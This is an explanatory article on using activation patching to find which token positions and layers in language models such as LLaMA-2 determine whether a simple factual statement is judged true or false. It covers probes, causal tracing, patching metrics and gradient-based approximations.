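# Activation patching to find where language models compute whether a statement is true

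## What it means to locate truth inside a language model

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal computations of a neural network influence its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of its internal values, inserts them into a run on a second input, and measures how much the second run's output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have used it on large language models that label simple statements as true or false, to find where inside the model the label comes from.

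In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family this text to continue: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Two examples come before it, a true statement about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi, each followed by its label, so that the model's most likely next word is TRUE or FALSE. To produce the correct answer, FALSE, for the right reason, the model has to relate the city to the country at some definite place in its computation.

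### From the text to an answer

LLaMA-2, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a transformer. Specifically, it is a decoder-only transformer, a network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each token in the prompt occupies one token position, and the model begins by looking up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. At this point the vector for "Canada" depends only on that word and, in some models, its place in the text.

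The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this passage in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Nothing overwrites the stream; layers only add to it. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state. If h(i, ℓ) stands for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling,

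h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a(i, ℓ) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(i, ℓ) that of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. For each position, it computes weights over that position and all the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and they are large where the current position's "query" vector matches the "key" vector of the position being weighted. The head then takes the weighted sum of the hidden states, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A layer has many heads working in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP applies the same nonlinear function to the hidden state at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads as mostly routing and combining information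 across positions, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position, here the colon, by a matrix that yields one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, including P(TRUE) and P(FALSE). The hidden states at "Chicago" and "Canada" affect the answer only through the information that attention heads carried from them to the colon, either directly or through other positions.

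### Where a verdict could be

Attention heads copy information from earlier positions but not later ones, because a model that could see the next token during training would not learn to predict it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) draws the computation as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell is a hidden state that receives input only from earlier columns, in its own row and the rows above it.

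The hidden state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. This is true before the first layer, and each layer preserves it because it computes the state at position i only from states at positions up to i. The prompts "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in America" contain the same tokens up to and including "in", so the model computes the same hidden states for both up to that point, at every layer. Because these states are identical for the false statement and the true one, they cannot encode whether either statement is true.

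Those early positions can hold information needed to judge the statement. The residual stream at "Chicago" may already contain the country the city belongs to, and by "in" the model may have made "Canada" an improbable continuation. Much of the computation may therefore happen early, but the model can't compare the city's country with the one in the statement until it reaches that country's name.

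The argument establishes only the earliest point at which the verdict could form. The verdict might form at "Canada", at the full stop, or somewhere in "This statement is". It might also not form until the colon, where attention heads could retrieve the city and the country separately and later layers could compare them. The architecture permits all of these, and only an experiment can show which one happens in a given model.

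The order of the layers also limits where a model can compute truth. The hidden state at "Canada" initially contains no information about Chicago, so at least one attention step has to come before a comparison there. An attention head can read only what earlier layers produced. If the model computed a verdict at the full stop only in the last layer, no later head could copy it to the colon, so it could not affect the answer.

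### Which "truth"

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean factuality, the truth or falsehood of a declarative statement about the world. For example, "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" is true, and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false.

This leaves out several things that people also call truthfulness. One is correct question answering. "France" is a good answer to "What country is Paris in?", but the question and answer together are not a statement, and Marks and Tegmark assign them no truth value. Another is honesty, which depends on whether speakers believe what they assert. "I like that plan" can be a lie regardless of any facts about the plan, and an honest speaker can assert a falsehood by mistake. A third is compliance with an instruction. A model that is told to answer a question incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt has followed the instruction but produced a false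 statement.

The distinction between computing truth and complying with the prompt matters in practice because the experiments measure the model's answer, and how that answer relates to truth depends on the prompt. A model that answers TRUE for true statements after "This statement is:" would answer TRUE for false ones if it were following an instruction to answer wrongly. A change in P(TRUE) is therefore evidence about truth only if we also account for what the prompt asks.

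Marks and Tegmark also use only simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements, to avoid confusing what a model doesn't know with how it represents what it has learned. For the city statements, they chose cities with more than 500,000 people, left out city-states and any name shared by two cities on the list, and sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Without that last step, a statement ending in "China" would have been true more often than not, and a model or a researcher's classifier could have scored well from the last word alone. They acknowledge that statements this simple cannot separate "true" from similar properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Nobody disputes where Chicago is, so whatever distinguishes true city statements from false ones also distinguishes what most people accept from what they reject.

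### Reading a property and using it

The older way to look for truth in a model is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how a researcher runs a model on labelled examples, collects the hidden states, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. If a linear classifier separates true statements from false ones at some layer, that layer contains the information in an accessible form.

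A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov traces this difficulty to the set-up. The researcher trains the probe after the model, and the probe's success depends on the hidden states and the labels, not on the model's output. A hidden state is a vector with thousands of components, and it can contain a lot of information that no later layer uses.

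Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) on BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words. They removed a grammatical property from the hidden states by repeatedly training linear probes for it and deleting the directions those probes relied on. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions. Belinkov also cites contrary evidence from work on subject-verb agreement, where adjusting hidden states along a probe's gradient improved the model's performance. Some probes therefore do pick out information a model uses, but high accuracy is not enough to identify which ones.

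Recent work finds the same gap for truth. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model they had instructed to answer True/False questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a hidden state into many separate features, to compare the features the probe weighted most with those the model's answer was most sensitive to. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top entries. Deleting 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that only the probe weighted flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements the contrast was weaker, 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features have some effect, but they are a poor guide to what drives the answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When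 Asked* (2026) reports a starker case in Minerva-7B, where a linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of up to 0.77, but removing what the probe had found changed the model's output in only 3 cases, no more than a control for an unrelated token did.

How easily a probe can read information from a hidden state does not reliably show whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the object positions influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from those positions, but changing the hidden states there had no effect on the output. This may be because attention had stopped carrying information from the object positions to the position that produces the answer.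 A language model could likewise contain an easily decoded judgment of whether a statement is true at a position and layer from which no attention head reads it.

An intervention directly tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher changes one hidden state, leaves the prompt and the model's weights alone, and lets the remaining layers run. If P(FALSE) falls, the change to that hidden state must have caused it, because nothing else differed. As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a researcher can run a network on the same sentence under any number of conditions. This is impossible in medicine, where a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

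Even so, an intervention can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a patch that takes information from a component the model ignores and puts it into one that is normally dormant but can affect the output. The answer changes as predicted, even though the unmodified model never used that route. Intervening on a whole hidden state shows that the state can change the answer, but not which information in it was responsible.

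### From aspirin to the city of Chicago

Patching in language models grew out of causal mediation analysis, a method for splitting an effect into the paths it takes. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the illness. Part of the drug's effect on the illness is then direct, and part runs through the aspirin, called the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output.

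They studied gender bias. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of that rise came through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". They found that much of the effect came through relatively few components.

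Meng and colleagues applied the idea to facts and called it causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored single hidden states from an undisturbed run to find which ones brought back "Seattle". Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Hidden states just before the prediction also mattered, as expected, but the early site in the middle of the sentence was a discovery. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name.

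Later work has complicated that picture. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped one real subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. They found that noise produced a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swaps did. They recommend swaps because noise may push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For most facts, the model needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and at least one other set of layers would also have sufficed. A peak in patching effects therefore shows where an intervention works, but not necessarily where the model stores the fact.

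Completing a fact is a different task from judging whether a statement is true. To complete the Space Needle prompt, the model must name a property of the subject, its city. For the Chicago prompt, the model must judge whether a given city and country match, and it answers with one of the same two words whatever the statement is about. Marks and Tegmark applied patching to this second task in 2023 by swapping "Chicago" for "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They found influential hidden states at the city name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt.

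These experiments look for the token positions where a patch changes the model's answer. The position of the swapped city must matter in some layer, since the two prompts differ there, so effects at other positions are more informative. The experiments also track the layers in which the effect appears and fades at each position. If a position matters in early layers but not in later ones, its information has presumably moved to other positions. Finally, the experiments identify which attention heads move the information from the city to the end of the statement, and from there to the colon.

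## How a patching experiment on true and false statements works

A patching experiment starts from two prompts that match token for token except at one word, which makes the final statement true in one prompt and false in the other. The researcher takes activations from the model's run on the source prompt and uses them to alter its run on the target prompt. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the source prompt ends with the true statement about Toronto and the target prompt with the false one about Chicago. Without patching, the model should answer TRUE to the source and FALSE to the target.

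### The procedure

For one pair of prompts, the steps are these.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the hidden state h_S(i, ℓ) at every token position i and layer ℓ. Record P(TRUE) and P(FALSE).
2. Run the model on the target prompt without any change and record the same two probabilities.
3. Run the target prompt again. When the computation reaches position i and layer ℓ, replace the target's own hidden state h_T(i, ℓ) with the stored h_S(i, ℓ), and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Record the two probabilities.
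4. Repeat step 3 for every other position and layer, with a single replacement in each run.

This produces a grid with one number per position and layer, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. They repeat this for many pairs and average the grids.

The set-up alone determines two parts of the grid. At positions before the swapped word, the patch replaces a hidden state with an identical one, so it has no effect. At the final colon, after the last layer, the patch supplies the state from which the model computes its answer, so the model must give the source's answer. A different result in either place indicates a bug in the code.

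Averaging makes sense only if position 7 holds the same kind of token in every pair. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used patching to compare models before and after instruction training. They kept only statements that fit the most common token pattern in each dataset. For city statements, the pattern was "The city of", a three-token name, "is in", a one-token country, and a full stop. They paired each true statement with an unused false one that had the same country and a different city. If all the matches had been used, they reused the last one, and if there had never been a match, they dropped the true statement. For Llama-3.1-8B, this left 238 pairs of city statements but only 25 pairs about the meanings of Spanish words.

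Patching every hidden state for all 238 pairs takes more than 100,000 runs. A city statement in this format has about ten tokens, and "This statement is:" adds four. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each pair has about 14 × 32 = 448 hidden states to patch, with one run for each.

### Measuring the change

Both Marks and Tegmark and Du and colleagues measure the answer by the log-probability difference,

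D = log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

which is positive when the model favours TRUE. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so D also equals the difference between the two tokens' raw scores, called logits. Let D_S and D_T be the values for the unaltered source and target, and D(i, ℓ) the value after a patch. The normalized effect is the share of the gap between them that the patch closes:

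E(i, ℓ) = (D(i, ℓ) − D_T) / (D_S − D_T)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Run | D | Normalized effect | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, unaltered | −3.0 | 0 | FALSE |
| Source, unaltered | +4.0 | 1 | TRUE |
| Target with patch A | +2.6 | 0.80 | TRUE |
| Target with patch B | −0.1 | 0.41 | FALSE |
| Target with patch C | −2.9 | 0.01 | FALSE |

On the unaltered target, the model gives FALSE about 20 times the probability of TRUE, since e³ ≈ 20. Patch A raises D by 5.6 out of a possible 7, a normalized effect of 0.8, and makes TRUE about 13 times as probable as FALSE.

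One can average over pairs by taking the mean of E at each position and layer. But if a pair's two unaltered answers hardly differ, the denominator of E is close to zero, and that pair can dominate the mean. It is safer to average the values of D first and then divide, or to leave such pairs out.

A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the patch changes the more probable answer from the target's to the source's. It is easy to understand but crude. Patch B closes 41% of the gap but doesn't count as a flip, whereas a patch that moves another target from −0.2 to +0.1 does. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that measures with a threshold can hide components that matter, or give all the credit to the one that happens to push the answer past the threshold. They prefer continuous measures for exploring a model and reserve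 accuracy for confirming a finished hypothesis.

Raw probabilities are continuous but distort the results in another way. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL while it completed facts about landmarks and other subjects, and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. So the choice of measure alone can determine whether the effect appears concentrated at one token position or spread over several.

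The log-probability difference has its own weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda also describe. The unaltered target run strongly favors FALSE, so any patch that merely damages the model and evens out its probabilities will raise D. In the invented example, a patch that left the model unable to choose between the two words would move D from −3 to 0, a normalized effect of 0.43, without carrying any information about truth. One check is whether log P(TRUE) itself rises. Another is to patch in unrelated states for comparison, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends. For true and false statements, a natural choice is the matching state from another false statement, which also comes from outside the target run but gives the model no reason to answer TRUE.

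Some published maps scale effects differently from the normalization used here. Du and colleagues average D over the pairs, then divide the range between the smallest and largest values in the grid into 20 equal bins. They set the lower ten bins to 0 and the upper ten to 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. This makes the maps cleaner but erases every effect in the lower half of the range. If the values ran from −3 to +4, for example, patch B would be set to 0. A patch with a value of 1 is among the strongest in its map, but its absolute effect may still be small.

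### Choosing the pair

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian finds those that handle language. With a pair of true and false statements, patching cannot detect anything the model does identically for both, including recognising that the prompt requires a label.

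How to interpret a patching effect depends on whether the pair differs in the subject or the object. Marks and Tegmark, like Du and colleagues, change the city and keep the country. Because "Canada" appears in both prompts, the hidden states at that word can differ only if attention heads have brought in something that depends on the city. An effect there is therefore evidence that information has moved to that word. If they had kept Chicago and changed the country, the states at the country's name would differ because the words differ, and an effect there would be hard to interpret. Patching would also have no effect at earlier words, where the states would be identical. Changing the object is still useful for showing what the model does once it has the same information about the city in both runs. In a set of statements that Du and colleagues drew from instruction-training data, most pairs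 differed in the object. These pairs had no common template, so the researchers sorted tokens into three groups (the differing words, the last token of the prompt and everything else) and averaged within each group.

Zhang and Nanda show that the result can depend strongly on which word is altered. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Patching found at most one of these heads when they altered the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the names in the opening clause.

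Instead of changing a word, researchers can add random noise to its embedding, as Meng and colleagues did. Zhang and Nanda found weaker peaks with word swaps than with noise. Swaps could just be less sensitive, so they also looked at what noise does inside the model. On ordinary sentences, the three name-copying heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. With a swapped name, they kept this pattern and attended to the other person. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the heads that steer these three, which recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalized effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, though they call this evidence tentative. Swaps gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic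 problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Another reason to swap words rather than add noise is that a swap gives two intelligible statements with opposite labels. If noise is added to "Chicago" in "The city of Chicago is in Canada", the result is neither true nor false, so there is no correct answer to compare with.

Both prompts in a pair also include labelled examples before the statement. Du and colleagues used two true and two false examples, fixed for each dataset, and shuffled their order from pair to pair so that the average would not depend on one ordering. Within a pair the order stayed the same, so the examples cannot explain any difference between source and target. Marks and Tegmark remark that such examples prime the model to consider whether a statement is true, and they left the examples out when they later plotted the hidden states. A patching map made with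 examples therefore shows how the model processes statements after this priming, and the same model might process "The city of Chicago is in Canada" quite differently in the middle of a story.

### Sufficient and necessary

Both of these studies copy states from the true prompt into the false one, but a researcher can also copy them in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, after experiments in which one prompt is intact and the other corrupted. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. They stress that neither result implies the other.

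The direction of patching can determine which attention heads an experiment finds. Suppose that a model answers TRUE only if two heads both signal that the statement is true. If a researcher patches either head's output alone from the true prompt into the false one, the answer does not change, because the other head still signals that the statement is false. The experiment therefore misses both heads. Patching from the false prompt into the true one finds both, because replacing either head's output is enough to stop the model from answering TRUE. Now suppose instead that either head's signal is enough for TRUE. Patching from true to false then finds both heads, while patching from false to true finds neither, because the remaining head keeps the answer at TRUE.

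With true and false statements, the two tests are more closely related than their names suggest, because neither prompt is corrupted. If TRUE requires both signals, the absence of either one is enough for FALSE. Patching from the false prompt into the true one therefore tests both what is necessary for TRUE and what is sufficient for FALSE. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, similarly pairs a preferred answer with a dispreferred one. It supports patching in both directions and uses noising by default.

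Marks and Tegmark, like Du and colleagues, patch in only one direction, so their maps show which states are sufficient to turn FALSE into TRUE. An empty cell in these maps does not show that the state is unnecessary.

A strong effect also needs careful interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two parts: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The model needs both parts, but patching the neuron alone restores "Prize" because the neuron's stored value already includes the head's contribution. Similarly, a hidden state at a full stop in layer 15 contains the results of the fifteen layers below it. If patching that state switches the answer, the state is enough to determine the answer, but the model may have computed the verdict several layers earlier or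 at another token.

### What to replace

Most experiments that look for where a model computes truth begin by patching the residual stream. Replacing a hidden state replaces everything that the embedding and all the layers so far have added at that position, so the patch is likely to have a visible effect if the position matters. But because it replaces all of this at once, the patch can't show which component supplied the information. To find the component, the researcher replaces only one attention head's output or one layer's MLP output and leaves the rest of the target's hidden state alone. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components.

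Patching one head can change everything downstream of it. If head A affects the answer, its output may go straight to the final position, or a later head B may use it and pass it on. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only one chosen component while the others receive their original inputs.

Single components often have small effects, so some researchers patch a block of neighbouring layers together to get a clearer signal. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and summing the effects. For blocks of three, five and ten MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the joint patch's peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The layers may do something together that none of them does alone, or the joint patch may keep the target's own information from re-entering between patched layers. In either case, the peak should not be read as the position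 of one important layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Finer parts multiply the cost. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so patching every head at each of 14 positions takes 14,336 runs for a single pair. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let a be an activation in the target run, a′ the matching activation in the source run, and δ = a′ − a the change that a patch would make. The true effect of the patch is

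Δ = D(a + δ) − D(a)

and attribution patching approximates it by

Δ̂ = ∇D(a) · δ

Here ∇D(a) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which D changes as each entry of a changes slightly. The approximation assumes that this rate stays constant from a to a′. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradients for all activations at once. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), two ordinary runs and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every component on a given pair of prompts.

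The linear assumption fails where the model's response is strongly curved. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the estimate misses important components. The first is saturated attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's weight on a token is the logistic function of a score, and that the score is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.0025. If the patch lowers the score by 8, the linear estimate is that the weight falls by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88. The second situation arises when a component pushes the answer one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimated total far too small.

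Kramár and colleagues fix the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. For the second, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires an extra backward pass per layer. They also use the estimates to rank components, then run real patches on the highest-ranked ones.

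Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the size and origin of the errors. They write the error as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D, a measure of how sharply the response curves. Most of that curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so a correction that looks only at the component cannot work.

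The error of gradient estimates depends greatly on which component is patched. For attention heads, the median error was between 4% and 7% in the four models reported. For the residual stream, it was 42% in GPT-2 small and 45% in Pythia-410M. Maps of truth across positions and layers are made by patching the residual stream, so gradient estimates are a poor substitute for real patches there. They are a more reasonable substitute when searching for attention heads.

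However, attribution patching is much less accurate for some heads than for the median head. One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the task with John and Mary. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, which would leave it off most shortlists.

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. Computing H in full is impractical for a large model, but computing Hδ takes only one more backward pass. The correction reduced the median error for the residual stream to about 14% in both models and moved the misranked head up to 12th place. A high ratio of the correction to the original estimate also indicates that the estimate may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components.

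When the change δ is large, the correction can overshoot. On the task with two names in Pythia-410M, the correction raised the error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

The correction helped much less on fact completion, the tested task closest to judging statements. Across five models, the error on the five most important heads was 42% to 69% before correction and 32% to 64% after the five-step version. These prompts differed by a random token, a less natural change than swapping one city for another. When the prompts differed by a landmark instead, the one-step correction roughly halved the average error over all heads in the two small models tested. No experiment used prompts that require a TRUE or FALSE answer.

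*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and a colleague, uses real patches to correct the estimates. They observed that the estimates for a given head tend to err in the same direction on every prompt of a task. They patched a sample of prompts exactly, calculated each head's average error, and added it to that head's estimated average on new prompts. On fact completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. The approach should suit truth maps, which are averages over many similar pairs, but for now a claim about a particular head still needs a real patch to support it.

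### When the model cannot do the task

The experiment assumes that the model answers TRUE to the source and FALSE to the target. Du and colleagues report one case where it did not. They patched using negated translations, such as "The Spanish word 'bosque' does not mean 'forest'," in a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on example instructions and answers. The model gave TRUE an average probability of 78.05% on the false statements.

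The model therefore already favored TRUE on the target before any patching. If FALSE had the remaining 22%, D was already about +1.3. A patch that did nothing would have left the model answering TRUE, and a researcher who looked only at the patched runs would have counted it as a success. Du and colleagues also conclude that, in such a case, even useless activations appear to work and patching cannot locate anything.

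The normalization makes the failure harder to see because it rescales each grid to run from 0 to 1, however narrow its original range. If every patched value of D lay between 1.2 and 1.5, the map would still have bright and dark cells, but the contrast would reflect small fluctuations. On the negated translations, the fine-tuned model's map correlated at −0.08 with its base model's map, compared with 0.97 or higher on the other six datasets. Only 15 pairs of negated translations were available, but the small sample doesn't explain the low correlation by itself, because on the same kind of statements the base model's map correlated at 0.99 with that of Mistral's official instruct model.

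When the gap D_S − D_T between the unaltered answers is near zero or negative, a patch has no difference in the answers to transfer. That is the case here, so the correlation of −0.08 is not evidence that fine-tuning moved the computation to entirely different places. Measuring the gap takes two runs per pair.

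## Which positions and layers decide the answer

Marks and Tegmark made their main patching map for LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers. The Chicago and Toronto prompts begin with the same two labelled lines. The first is "The city of Tokyo is in Japan. This statement is: TRUE". The second has the same form, but places Hanoi in Poland and ends with FALSE.

These examples make TRUE or FALSE the likely next word, but they also fit a rule that ignores the facts and alternates the labels, which would make the third one TRUE. A model that followed this rule would give both prompts the same answer, and patching activations between them could not change it.

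From the city name onwards, the last line has nine tokens: the city, "is", "in", "Canada", the full stop, "This", "statement", "is" and the colon. With 40 layers, that makes 360 hidden states to patch, each in its own run. Marks and Tegmark plotted the log-probability difference without normalizing it, so the baseline for each value in their map is the value for the unaltered Chicago prompt, not zero.

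### Three groups of hidden states

Marks and Tegmark identified three groups of hidden states where a patch pushed the answer towards TRUE.

| Group | Token position | Layers | Proposed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The city name | Early | Which city the statement is about |
| (b) | "Canada" and the full stop | Early-middle to middle, up to layer 15 at the full stop | Something about the whole statement |
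| (c) | The colon | Later | The coming answer |

Group (c) is the easiest to interpret. Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output matrix directly to these hidden states, skipping the remaining layers, and the highest-scoring tokens included "true", "True" and "TRUE". The model has therefore already computed an answer by these layers, and a patch here copies that answer from one run to the other. The answers in the prompt's examples are all in capitals, so the other spellings suggest that these states encode the word's meaning before later layers determine its spelling. A patch at the colon would work equally well if the model had computed its answer from something other than the statement's truth.

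Group (a) must exist regardless of what the model does later. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the embedding at the city's position. Replacing the embedding of "Chicago" with that of "Toronto" therefore makes the input to the first layer identical to that of the source run. All later computation is then identical too, so the normalized effect is exactly 1. This would be true even for a model that ignores truth and answers TRUE whenever the city's name begins with T.

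The guarantee weakens with each layer. Attention heads at later positions get one chance per layer to copy information about Chicago, so they have had one after layer 1 and ten after layer 10. A patch on the city name can't undo copying that has already happened. An early effect at the city name is therefore uninformative, but the layer where the effect fades shows when the other positions have collected the information the answer depends on.

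An effect at the colon after the last layer is also guaranteed, so only group (b) could have been absent. If attention heads at the colon had copied information about the city directly from the city name, the map would have shown an effect at the city name in early layers, an effect at the colon in late layers, and none in between.

Patching on other tasks also produces the two outer groups. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* used sentences like "the linguist will see the student", followed by a passive version that the model had to complete with "linguist".

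*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched three models, including OLMo-2-13B, and found that the position where a patch worked moved from the subject in early layers to the final token in late layers. *For What Reason?* (2026) reports a similar shift in a LLaMA model that had to distinguish causation from contrast in sentences that differed in whether they used "so" or "yet". Patching the attention output at that word altered the answer in early-to-middle layers, while patching the whole hidden state at the final token flipped it from around layer 15. The experiment patched only those two positions, so it could not have detected an influential position between them. Groups (a) and (c) are therefore what one would expect in almost any task where an early word determines a later answer, and they reveal little about truth in particular.

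### Following the information

After any layer, the hidden states at the nine positions together contain the whole difference between the two runs, so patching all nine at once would reproduce the source's answer. The map shows how much of that difference a single state can carry. Across the layers, the position that carries most of it changes from the city name to the end of the statement and then to the colon. This shift is the evidence that information flows through the prompt.

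The layer where a patch stops having an effect helps show which layers move information between positions. The hidden state at the full stop after layer 15 can reach the colon only through attention heads in layer 16 and above. If patching the full stop changes the answer after layer 15 but not after layer 16, then heads in layer 16 were the last to move information from it that affected the answer. When the effect fades over several layers, heads in all of those layers probably move some of the information.

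*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to prompts that specify the length of the sentence the model should write. Patching the token that names the unit of length starts to work at around layer 4, which indicates that information about the length has reached that token, and stops working after layer 18. Presumably a later token reads the information at that point, and whatever the earlier token still contains about length from layer 19 onwards no longer affects the output.

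The three groups don't include the words "is" and "in" between the city and the country, or "This", "statement" and the second "is". The simplest explanation is that heads at the end of the statement read directly from the city name, and heads at the colon read directly from the end of the statement. But if "This", "statement" and the second "is" each held a copy of the same information, patching one position at a time could miss all three.

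Effects that appear one after another also don't prove that each group gets its information from the one before. Some of the information at the colon might come directly from "Chicago" in early layers, and the rest from the full stop. To rule this out, a researcher has to block particular connections and check whether the answer gets worse. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) used both patching and these knockouts on a model that chooses among options with names and descriptions. Patching showed where the states were sufficient for the right choice, knockouts showed what the choice depended on, and the two methods agreed on the layers involved. The Chicago map is based only on patching.

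### From position to content

Marks and Tegmark use the location of group (b) to propose what it encodes. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Copying a group (b) state from the Toronto run into the Chicago run moves the answer towards TRUE.
2. The group lies over the last word of the statement and the full stop, the first positions where the model has the whole statement available.
3. The states in the group therefore encode information about the whole statement.
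4. Since this information affects the choice between TRUE and FALSE, it is, or includes, whether the statement is true.

Patching establishes the first step for this pair of prompts, and the second step describes where the effects appeared. Marks and Tegmark infer the third from position and present it as a suggestion. They call the fourth a hypothesis and spend much of the rest of their paper testing it.

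Patching partly supports the third step. The prompts differ only in the city, so the effect shows that information depending on the city has reached the end of the statement, but not that the model has combined this information with "Canada".

Suppose the state at the full stop encodes only which country the city is in: the United States in the Chicago run, Canada in the Toronto run. Heads at the colon later read this country and the one named in the statement, and compare them. No state at the full stop would then encode whether the statement is true. But a patch there would still replace "United States" with "Canada", so the two countries would match at the colon and the answer would move towards TRUE. The map would therefore still have a group (b).

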